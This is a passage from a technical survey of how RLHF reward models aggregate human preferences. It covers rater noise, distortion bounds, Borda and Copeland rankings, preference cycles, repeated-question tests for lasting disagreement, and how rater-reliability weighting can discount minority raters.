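The last column shows why by comparing how far each kind of rater moves the share away from one half. Near zero the logistic curve is almost straight, with σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4, so a noisy rater's effect is nearly proportional to how much the rater cares. At β = 1, a majority rater picks A only 52% of the time, and these choices mostly cancel out, whereas a minority rater picks B 71% of the time. Minority raters care nine times as much and have 8.4 times the effect, so they prevail despite being outnumbered four to one. At β = 5, a minority rater has four times the effect of a majority rater, and the two groups balance. If nobody makes errors, every rater has the same effect and the larger group wins.

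The developer's assumed β only rescales the fitted gap between options, so it cannot change which option is ahead. The raters' actual β can affect the order. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three options and two equally large groups in which halving the raters' β, from 1 to 0.5, swaps the top two options in the fitted ranking. The ranking fitted to the noisier raters, those with the lower β, is the one that matches average utility.

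Inferring how much people care from the noise in their choices takes many comparisons. Putting A's share two standard errors below one half takes about 2,000 comparisons of this one pair when β = 1, and about 160,000 when β = 0.1.

It also works only if errors become rarer as the gap grows. Under the flip model with error rate ε, A's share is 0.8 − 0.6ε, which is above one half for every ε below one half, so B never wins.

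Even with unlimited data, anonymous choices do not determine which option has the higher average utility. The population with β = 5 splits almost exactly in half, as it would if every rater were indifferent. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for error-free raters by comparing two populations. In the first, B's utility is 3 higher than A's for half the raters and 1 lower for the other half. In the second, it is 1 higher for half and 3 lower for the other half. Both populations split evenly between A and B, but B's average utility is 1 higher than A's in the first and 1 lower in the second. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to every continuous model of choice, including the Boltzmann model.

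### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how far a method's average utility can fall below the best achievable. In their setting, every rater has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the Boltzmann model with the same β. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

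If each rater gives one comparison and there are many options, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

They also prove that standard preference training, when nothing holds the chatbot close to its original behaviour, has a distortion of at most the square of this number:

| Raters' β | Chance of choosing utility 0 over utility 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard training |
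|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The lower limit comes from a population with a small minority that has strong preferences. In this example, β = 5 and there are many options, one of which is special. About 2.5% of raters give the special option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The other 97.5% give the special option 0 and every other option 0.01. Raters then split evenly on every pair of options, including pairs that contain the special one. The data therefore don't show which option is special, and a random guess will almost certainly miss it. Yet its average utility is 0.0247, about 2.5 times the others' average of 0.0098.

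This happens because the logistic function flattens at large utility gaps. A minority rater here cares 100 times as much as a majority rater but moves the share only 39 times as much. The general bound is the ratio of the function's slope at zero, which is 1/4, to its average slope between 0 and β, which is s = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. This ratio, 1/(4s), approaches 1 as β approaches 0 and grows roughly as β/2 when β is large. If the function were linear, the choices would reveal average utility exactly.

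Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It skips the reward and looks for a mix of answers that gets at least half of the choices, on average, against any other mix. Let N be the average utility of this mix and U the best achievable. Drawing straight lines above and below the logistic curve gives

(the mix's share against the best option) − 1/2 ≤ β(N/4 − sU).

The left side is at least zero, so N/4 ≥ sU and U/N ≤ 1/(4s), which is the lower limit again. The proof for standard training uses the straight-line approximation twice, once for the Borda winner and once for the option with the highest average utility, and this squares the bound. The true value may be lower than the square, but for large β it is at least about β, twice the Nash learning guarantee.

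The difference becomes much larger when developers penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best chatbot that moves no further from that behaviour. The distortion of standard training, however, can grow exponentially with β, and it can be unbounded if developers choose the two options in a pair together instead of independently.

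Their construction for the exponential case, with numbers filled in, shows that a tiny group can also win. Suppose β = 10 and nearly everyone gives A a utility of 0.1, B a utility of 0 and C a utility of 1. One rater in 5,000 gives B a utility of 1 and both A and C a utility of 0. C beats both A and B almost every time, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because of the few raters who prefer B. If developers pair A and B with C more than about 21,000 times as often as with each other, the fit gives B a higher reward than A, although A's average utility is 500 times as high. This does no harm if the chatbot can give answer C. But if the original model almost never gave C, the penalty keeps the chatbot from switching to it, and training pushes the chatbot from A towards B.

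Such lopsided sampling is unlikely in practice. The sampled answers more often come from the original model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get in that case.

Low distortion also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for a particular minority, because average utility can be high while one group does badly. Some later work therefore measures distortion separately for each group. The ratio also assumes that 0.1 units of utility mean the same for every rater.

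### A compromise can help the minority

A Borda ranking sometimes gives a minority more than a majority vote would. Suppose 51% of raters rank four options A, C, D, B from best to worst, the other 49% rank them B, C, D, A, and nobody makes errors. These are the percentages of raters who prefer the option in each row to the option in each column:

| | A | B | C | D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
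| A | – | 51 | 51 | 51 | 0.510 |
| B | 49 | – | 49 | 49 | 0.490 |
| C | 49 | 51 | – | 100 | 0.667 |
| D | 49 | 51 | 0 | – | 0.333 |

A beats every other option by a majority vote, but the fitted reward is highest for C, which everyone ranks second. Choosing C gives the 49% their second choice instead of their last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as preferring broad acceptability to deep support, and they report the classic complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

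Whether the compromise is good depends on how strongly people hold their preferences, which rankings don't record. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of people who want a text summarised. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. With β = 1, however, raters choose a medium summary over either alternative 50.3% of the time, so it gets the highest reward.

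Developers can lose the compromise if they have several raters label each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. The fitted reward then ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, which is known in voting theory as the Copeland rule. In the example above, A wins three contests, C two, D one and B none, so A now gets the highest reward. The ranking is exactly that of the 51%, with the minority's favourite in last place. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent developers take such a majority vote and discard the minority's labels as noise.

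Xiao and colleagues regard this as a strength, because an option that beats all others by majority vote always comes first. They prove that the fit has the same property without a majority vote if only one person labels each pair, as is common in practice, and they suggest that this helps explain why standard training works well. But the "majority" for each pair is then a single rater. If a different person labels each of A's three comparisons in the example, A has only a 13% chance of winning them all. A reward model that gives similar answers similar scores also combines labels from many related pairs, so its scores probably reflect something closer to the vote shares. Xiao and colleagues also prove that standard training fails group preference matching, a criterion meant to ensure fairness between subgroups.

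Borda rankings also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example, the majority could falsely claim to prefer D to C. C's score would fall from 0.667 to 0.497, and A would win with 0.510. If the minority made the same false claim too, D would win with 0.667, and everybody would get their third choice instead of their second.

### Options that nobody wants can change the winner

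The compromise, C, wins in that example only because D is among the options. Without D, the Borda scores are 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, so A wins. Including D raises C's score relative to A's because everyone prefers C to D. If developers sample A, B and C equally often, D has to make up only about 1.4% of the sampled options for C to win. By including or leaving out a few poor answers, a developer could therefore unknowingly determine whether the majority's favourite or the compromise wins.

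Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in answers to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they estimated how much each political group valued each answer and calculated the Borda scores under different sampling frequencies. Changing the frequencies could change the ranking of answers in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking.

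One survey question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With uniform sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third preference of each political group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, and a 20% shift in the sampling changed the Borda winner. The survey answers came from real people, but nobody compared pairs of answers. The rewards were inferred from a choice model, so these figures show what a pooled fit would do if that model were right.

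In a Boltzmann model, the ratio between the probabilities of any two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), can fail for a population even if it holds for each member. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) use the example of guessing someone's favourite pet, where half the people like dogs and half like cats. With the options "dog" and "cat", each gets 50%. If "feline" is added, the dog lovers still choose "dog", while the cat lovers split evenly between the two synonyms, so the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. A single Boltzmann rater with equal rewards for all three would choose each a third of the time.

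The same thing happens if both groups consist of Boltzmann raters with β = 1 who value their own animal at 4 more than the other. Each person's odds of choosing "dog" over "cat" stay the same when "feline" is added. But across the population, "dog" goes from exactly as popular as "cat" to 1.9 times as popular, because about half of the cat lovers' choices move from "cat" to "feline", while the dog lovers almost always still choose "dog".

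This can reverse what a reward model learns when raters choose from more than two answers. Xu and colleagues asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, using GPT-3.5 to produce short answers and GPT-4 to produce more informative ones. In both of their tests, a large majority preferred the informative answers. The learned reward correctly favoured those answers when each query had one of each kind, but it favoured the short answers when each query had one short answer and three informative ones.

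Suppose people care only about the kind of answer, and 70% want an informative one and choose among the three at random. Each informative answer gets 23.3% of the choices and the short one gets 30%, so the fit gives the short answer a reward higher by ln(30/23.3) = 0.25. With two answers per query, it would have given the informative one a reward higher by 0.85. The short answer gets the highest reward only because the majority's choices are split, and the minority would be at an equally arbitrary disadvantage if its own answer were the one with several versions.

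Pairwise comparisons avoid this direct vote-splitting, but near-copies still affect the Borda scores. For example, D could be a slightly worse paraphrase of C. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that reduces an answer's weight as the number of similar answers grows. It provably keeps the rewards stable when someone adds a near-copy, provided that raters are almost evenly split between an answer and its near-copy. That condition fails if everyone can see that C is better than D.

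### Preferences that no single reward can fit

Sometimes the pooled choices do not form a ranking, even though every rater is consistent. Xiao and colleagues give the classic example, a Condorcet cycle, in which a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

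All three answers have a Borda score of one half, so a Boltzmann fit gives them equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair. A developer who looked only at the reward would conclude that people have no preference. Nash learning also treats the three answers alike, by giving each a third of the time. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that even with three raters, the probability of a cycle among some of the answers approaches one as the number of answers grows.

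*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a test that also detects milder conflicts. The test converts the split on each pair into log-odds and adds them up around three answers, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. If a single Boltzmann reward fits, the sum is r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A) = 0. For the cycle, the sum is 3 ln 2, or 2.08. For the earlier example with utilities of 10, 3 and 2, it is ln 9, or 2.20, so no single Boltzmann reward fits those pooled choices even though the majorities are in a consistent order.

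Dong and colleagues then ask how the outcome depends on what the reward model can distinguish. A typical reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from those. Two answers with the same embedding must get the same reward. Let p be the true split on a pair of answers, p̃ the average split over all pairs that look the same to the model, and q the split that the fitted reward predicts. The loss beyond the unavoidable minimum is exactly

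average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ q).

The first part, the embedding loss, measures what the model misses because it cannot distinguish some answers from each other. The second part, the agreement cost, measures how far the preferences between answers it can distinguish are from fitting any single reward.

Suppose the embedding represents A and C in the cycle identically. B loses to A by two to one and beats C by the same margin, so the average split is even and the cycle is hidden. The embedding loss is 0.057 for each pair of different answers, and the agreement cost is zero. With an embedding that distinguishes all three answers, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the conflict becomes visible but the reward fits no better.

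They prove a general lower bound on the extra loss, for rewards whose gaps are not too large:

extra loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)P, with ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃, and P is a weighted frequency of visible cycles in which every majority exceeds one half by at least δ. As the embedding gets more detailed, e never increases and the guaranteed minimum for P never decreases.

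The same pattern appeared in simulated data and in three sets of human judgments about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies. As the embedding gained dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which the researchers take as evidence that a more detailed embedding can make a reward model worse.

A more detailed embedding can always reproduce the rewards that a coarser one allowed by ignoring the extra detail, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Any increase in the total loss must come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards. The decomposition does show that a better embedding cannot remove the part of the loss that comes from fitting one reward to conflicting preferences.

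A model can also have a low total loss while ignoring a minority's preference. If 5% of raters always prefer answers with some feature, such as a warning about allergens, and everyone else is indifferent, the pooled split is 52.5% to 47.5%. A model that cannot detect the feature predicts an even split, and its loss rises by only 0.00125 per comparison, about a forty-fifth of the loss in the three-way cycle. A developer who chose the embedding by its total loss would have almost no reason to keep the feature.

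## Can the data separate inconsistent raters from raters with different values?

Suppose 70% of the answers to a question favour reply A and 30% favour reply B. These answers could come from an inconsistent population, in which every rater leans towards A but picks it only 70% of the time, or from a divided one, in which 70% of raters always pick A and 30% always pick B. A chatbot that gives reply A suits everyone in the inconsistent population, but in the divided one it gives 30% of people a reply they would always reject. If each rater answers once and the dataset doesn't record who answered, the two populations produce the same data, however many raters take part.

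### What anonymous answers reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what such data can reveal, without assuming any reward or rationality model. For a given question, each rater has fixed probabilities of preferring A, preferring B and having no preference. A rater who has no preference but must choose flips a fair coin. Let m be a rater's probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. Three numbers then describe the population:

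- μ, the average of m, is the average preference.
- τ, the variance of m across raters, is the lasting disagreement.
- α is the average probability of having no preference.

The share of answers for A is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous forced choices determine only μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that α can then take any value from 0 to 1 − |μ|, and τ any value from 0 to 1 − α − μ². If 70% of answers are for A, for example, μ is 0.4, so α could be as high as 0.6, and τ could be as high as 0.84 if α is 0. They also prove that if two populations have the same μ, no test on anonymous choices can guarantee telling them apart with an error rate below one half, the rate a coin toss achieves.

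### Asking the same rater twice

A rater picks A with probability p = (1 + m)/2. If the same rater answers twice, independently, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p) = (1 − m²)/2. Averaged over raters, this is (1 − average of m²)/2. Answers from two different raters differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

different-rater disagreement − same-rater disagreement = (average of m² − μ²)/2 = τ/2.

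The table applies this identity to the two populations and adds one in which many raters are guessing.

| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with themselves | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0.42 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference and guess | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

A small number of repeat answers can distinguish the inconsistent population from the divided one. If ten raters each answer the same question twice and none changes their answer, the inconsistent population is a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only 0.4% of the time.

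The guessing population is harder to recognise because it has some lasting disagreement even though nobody in it prefers B. The same disagreement rates, 0.42 and 0.30, would arise if 11% of raters always picked B and the rest picked A 79% of the time. Two answers per rater therefore aren't enough to distinguish a small minority that always picks B from a population that is guessing.

A "no preference" button can make the distinction. In the guessing population, 40% of raters would choose A, 60% would press the button and nobody would choose B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions identify only τ and allowing abstention identifies only α, so a developer who wants both numbers needs both kinds of data.

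Their tests use only synthetic data, built from the constructions in their proofs. They simulated questions that called for one of three responses: removing noise, personalising the chatbot or asking raters for more information. Each question had 512 anonymous answers and between 2 and 64 extra answers of each new kind. A rule that used only the anonymous answers did little better than chance. Repeats alone did not identify the questions that needed more information, and abstentions alone did not separate noise from lasting disagreement. Using both reliably identified the right response in all three cases. These results confirm the algebra but do not show how real raters behave when asked the same question again.

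### Measuring how much each rater cares

Knowing τ doesn't tell a developer which reply has the higher average utility, because a small group may care more about the choice than a large one. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many repeated answers are needed to identify that reply. It assumes that all raters follow the Boltzmann model with the same known β and have utilities between 0 and 1, but allows any differences in taste. If average utilities differ by at least g, the number of repeats needed per rater and question grows in proportion to log(1/g).

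The obvious method, which estimates each rater's gap by maximum likelihood and averages the results, can need about 1/g² repeats. It restricts the estimates to the possible range, and this biases them for raters near the edge. One of the methods that Aiyer and Shao propose estimates the gap of a rater who picked A in W out of d answers as

(H_W − H_{d−W}) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0.

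The estimate stays finite even if the rater gives the same answer every time, and its bias shrinks exponentially as d grows.

In the Pell Grant example with β = 5, single answers split evenly although the minority cares far more. With one or two answers per rater, the estimate is still a tie. With three, it favours the answer that includes the information, which has the higher average utility. But the margin is so small that a developer would need about 32,000 raters to detect it at two standard errors. With ten answers per rater, about 320 raters are enough.

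### What repeated answers can miss

These calculations treat a rater's repeated answers as independent draws, but people remember what they said. If half the raters in the inconsistent population repeat their earlier answer, same-rater disagreement falls from 0.42 to 0.21, and the identity gives a lasting disagreement of 0.42 when the true figure is zero. A long delay before asking again reduces this problem, but it also gives raters time to change their minds, which the identity counts as inconsistency.

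Another assumption is that the coin is fair, meaning that raters with no preference pick A and B equally often. Suppose instead that half the raters have no preference and pick A 90% of the time because it is longer, while a quarter prefer A and a quarter prefer B. A again gets 70% of the choices, even though the raters who care are evenly split. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the coin is biased by an unknown amount, anonymous choices don't determine even the average preference.

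Lasting disagreement can also come from any stable difference between raters other than values, such as different grading standards or different readings of the task. Suppose 40% of raters know enough medicine to notice a wrong dose in reply B and the rest guess. This produces the guessing population in the table, even though all the raters may want the same thing from a medical answer.

### Patterns across several questions

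Saravanan and colleagues consider one question at a time. Answers to several related questions can reveal more if the developer is willing to assume a rationality model. Suppose there are two types of rater, each following the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and with its own reward. If a share w has reward r₁ and the rest have reward r₂, then

P(A over B) = w σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + (1 − w) σ(r₂(A) − r₂(B)).

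*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with at least five options, the anonymous splits on all pairs almost always determine both types' rewards and the share w. Counting the unknowns helps explain why the threshold is five. Adding a constant to all of a type's rewards changes nothing, so each type has one fewer unknown than there are options. Including w, five options give 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 unknowns and ten pairs, while four options give seven unknowns and only six pairs.

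"Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution would never hit one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses an exception in which half the raters have some reward r and the other half have the opposite reward, −r. Because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, every pair of options splits evenly, as if every rater were indifferent. Real groups are rarely exact opposites or exactly equal in size, but populations close to this one will produce nearly even splits and take a great deal of data to recognise. The guarantee also requires exactly two types. Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures in general as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

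Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each rater to choose among three options instead of two. Suppose half the raters prefer long replies and assign rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to a long, a medium and a short reply, while the other half prefer short replies and assign the reverse. Raters then split evenly on every pair. But when they choose among all three replies at once, only 12% pick the medium one, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length.

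A theorem from econometrics makes this general. One three-way choice from each of infinitely many raters determines the whole distribution of tastes, provided that the following conditions hold:

- Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- Raters follow the Boltzmann formula for three or more options.
- The features of the options vary enough, including around zero.
- The options shown to a rater don't depend on the rater's tastes.
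- Extreme tastes are sufficiently rare.

The theorem doesn't fully resolve whether raters are inconsistent or have different values. Suppose every rater likes long replies on some days and short ones on others. If each rater makes only one three-way choice, the data look the same as if one group always liked long replies and another always liked short ones. We can learn from three-way choices that tastes vary, but we need repeated answers from the same raters to tell whether they vary between people or within them.

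Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each rater made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The algorithm alternates between estimating which type each rater belongs to and training a separate language model for each type. These are the accuracies of the best model for each group:

| Training | Group 1 (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third group (40%) |
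|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Separate models, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The preferences of the two opposite groups largely cancel out in the pooled model. The model predicts the third group's choices well but does little better than chance for the opposite groups, who make up 60% of raters. Three-way choices improve accuracy for these groups, but accuracy remains far below what is possible when the groups are known. Part of the improvement may come simply from the extra information in each three-way choice.

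Many two-way comparisons from the same rater would also work. Chidambaram and colleagues show that each rater must make at least as many varied comparisons as the reward has features. The LLaMA model mentioned earlier has 4,096 features, so every rater would need to make at least 4,096 comparisons. The proof also assumes that the developer knows the exact probability of each choice.

### When raters miss the difference

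All these results across questions assume that every rater applies the same β to every pair. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), β instead varies between pairs, because some differences are harder to notice than others. The log-odds of choosing A are

η + βΔ,

where β measures the attention that raters can give to this pair, and η is a default habit, such as choosing the longer reply. The following explanations all produce the same 70% share for A:

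| Reward gap Δ | Attention β | Default η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.85 |

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the replies are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A reply with a subtle but dangerous error might get 45% of the votes against a correct one, and a Boltzmann fit would give it almost the same estimated value.

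Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly. More choices of the same kind therefore cannot favour one explanation over another, though a prior can. Even if raters have no default habits, any reward that agrees with the majority on every pair fits the data, because attention can be adjusted separately for each pair. The usual trade-off between β and the scale of the reward then applies to each pair separately, so it can affect the ranking as well as the scale.

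In one example, all raters agree that A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but they are much more attentive when comparing B with C. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The majority chooses the more valuable option in every pair, but B has the highest Borda score, 0.64 against 0.60 for A, so a pooled fit ranks B first.

Uneven attention can also be mistaken for a mixture of raters. Here the log-odds around the cycle of three replies sum to 2, whereas under a single Boltzmann reward they would sum to zero. A nonzero sum in pooled data therefore doesn't show that raters have different values.

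Xing looked for such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis excluded ties, which were 31% of all comparisons in the dataset, and covered 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No single reward could represent 4.2% of the log-odds, measured by squared size, whereas sampling noise alone would produce an average of 2.5% (p = 0.008). The mismatch is probably real, but it adds only about 0.001 bits of loss per comparison once sampling noise is removed. It was largest for coding questions, which may require more attention from raters. However, as Xing acknowledges, the votes came from many people and many prompts, which could have produced the mismatch without any lapse of attention.

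Repeating questions would help only partly here. If no rater notices the difference between two replies, every rater's answers will vary when they see the pair again. These answers correctly show that the raters have no lasting disagreement, but they can't show that one reply is much better than the other.

### How stable are real preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences are not stable attitudes. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

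In this analysis, a pair of scores is inconsistent if the same person gave them to two very similar items and they differ by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%). In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 were (36%). The typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

The average difference across all the PRISM pairs was 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with only 20% of them differing by 15 or more. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered unequal in harm, so a rater could score them 15 points apart without being inconsistent. The other 281 comparisons, between equivalent prompts, are a better measure of consistency. In 71% of them, the two scores were within 15 points, and in 17% they were more than 30 points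 apart. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a differently worded version of the same request 0.

In PRISM, they also examined 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to an identical exchange. They classified 57% as having no underlying attitude, such as a greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified another 32% as opinions formed on the spot, mostly about value-laden questions. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't show how common each kind is in the whole dataset.

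In PluriHarms, consistency was also related to how harmful raters found the prompts, with the more consistent half scoring them 13 points higher for harm on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but it's not clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent whatever they think of each prompt, which could explain part of the relationship. Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore remove lenient raters for their opinions rather than for carelessness. Demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so there is no sign that the filter would single out a particular demographic group.

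Evidence from Ghafouri and colleagues shows that some disagreement is noise, although researchers who want AI systems to reflect a range of values often treat disagreement as a legitimate difference between people. The evidence doesn't show that most disagreement is noise. Most scores for equivalent prompts were fairly stable, and scores may vary more than choices do. Someone who gives a reply 60 one day and 80 the next might prefer it to the alternative both times.

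Researchers would need to compare how often raters disagree with each other and how often they change their own answers to the same questions. The reported disagreement rate for HH-RLHF is 37%. Almost none of that disagreement would be lasting if raters changed their own answers 35% of the time, and almost all of it would be if they did so 5% of the time. Researchers still could not tell from this comparison whether the lasting disagreement came from different values. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would answer consistently, and clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

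### What a dataset must record

Widely used preference datasets rarely contain what these tests need. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because most others almost never show the same item to the same person twice. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, according to Aiyer and Shao, which is fewer than three votes each. To separate inconsistency from different values, a dataset needs most of the following:

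| What to record | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| A code that links each rater's answers | Variation within one person from variation between people |
| Some questions repeated after a delay | Inconsistency from lasting disagreement |
| Repeats with new wording and the replies in a different order | Preferences from reactions to wording or position |
| Separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare" | Weak preferences from guesses, and ties from incomparable replies |
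| How each rater understood the instructions | Different values from different readings of the task |
| Time spent, and what the rater knew or could check | Replies of similar value from differences that raters missed |

Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat answers for only a small subset of the data and single answers for the rest. A modest subset can reveal even a small group of raters with different values. If all raters picked B by mistake 5% of the time, only about one in 400 would pick it twice. So if five out of 100 raters pick B both times, those five are very unlikely to have done so by chance.

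## What do methods that discount unreliable raters do to a minority?

Few preference datasets contain repeated answers, so developers usually can't measure how consistent a rater is. Methods that discount unreliable raters measure agreement with the other raters instead. Agreement is a good guide to care and skill when everyone wants the same thing, but when a minority wants something different, these methods reduce its influence, however carefully its members choose.

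### How the methods estimate reliability

Most of these methods run the same loop:

1. Give every rater the same reliability and fit one reward to all the choices.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability from how well that rater's choices fit the reward.
3. Refit the reward, giving more weight to the raters who scored well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the idea in 1979, for observers with unknown error rates. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted it to pairwise choices. Their model, Crowd-BT, adds a flip rate for each rater to the Boltzmann model:

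P(rater k picks A) = ηₖσ(Δ) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(−Δ).

ηₖ is the probability that rater k reports the true preference. A rater with η = 1 follows the Boltzmann model. With η = 0.5 the formula gives 50% whatever the gap, so the rater's choices have no effect on the reward. With η = 0 every choice counts as its opposite. Chen and colleagues intend this case for raters who are malicious or have misunderstood the task.

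The other common formula gives each rater a separate rationality parameter:

P(rater k picks A) = σ(βₖΔ).

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole and Agarwal, 2026) fits this version by adding hidden variables that make the logistic likelihood behave like a Gaussian one, which simplifies each update. In the paper's experiments, the fit held up well against spammers and raters who deliberately answered wrongly.

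Both formulas use the same gap Δ for every rater on a given pair. They allow raters to differ in how reliably they judge that gap, but they cannot represent a rater whose own gap is different.

The loop's result can also depend on its starting point, because the joint fit can have several peaks. Chen and colleagues start every rater at η = 1, reasoning that most raters are good. They suggest that a developer who expects many bad raters should test the pool on pairs with known answers. If no expert has supplied answers, the developer can use pairs that more than ten raters have compared and at least 90% of them agree on. A group that makes up less than a tenth of the raters could fail a test built from those pairs because its values differ from the majority's.

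Some methods, such as that of Luo and colleagues, estimate a reliability for each comparison instead of each rater. This creates so many unknowns that the fit depends on assuming that most comparisons are reliable, and a penalty concentrates on "the minority that does not fit".

### A consistent dissenter and a careless conformist

Suppose two raters compare pairs of options whose rewards differ by 1 under the shared reward. One rater holds the majority's values but picks the wrong option by mistake on 5% of the pairs. The other makes no mistakes but has different values, and prefers the option with the lower shared reward on 30% of the pairs. Each rater's best-fitting β is the value at which σ(β) equals that rater's rate of agreement with the shared reward.

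| Rater | Agreement with the shared reward | Fitted β | Effect of one choice on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, slips 5% of the time | 95% | 2.94 | × 19 |
| Minority, never slips | 70% | 0.85 | × 2.3 |

The careless rater counts about 3.5 times as much as the careful one. The last column assumes a new pair, A and B, where one candidate reward puts A ahead by 1 and the other puts B ahead by 1. If one careless majority rater picks A and three minority raters pick B, the odds still favour A by 19 to 12.7.

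Crowd-BT gives the same result when the reward gaps between options are large. The careless rater then has η = 0.95 and the minority rater η = 0.70, so their choices again multiply the odds by 19 and 2.3. Repeating questions would instead make the minority rater look more reliable, since the careless rater would contradict an earlier answer on 9.5% of pairs and the minority rater on none.

The figure of 3.5 holds the reward fixed. In the full loop the reward can adapt too, and it partly accommodates the minority by shrinking the gaps on disputed pairs. Suppose 80% of raters resemble the careless one and 20% resemble the dissenter, everyone's own gaps are equally large, and all the dissenters object to the same 30% of pairs. With many choices per pair, the loop then gives these results:

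| | Equal weights | After one round | When stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rater's β divided by minority rater's β | 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Fitted gap on disputed pairs, as a share of the gap on agreed pairs | 36% | 50% | 54% |

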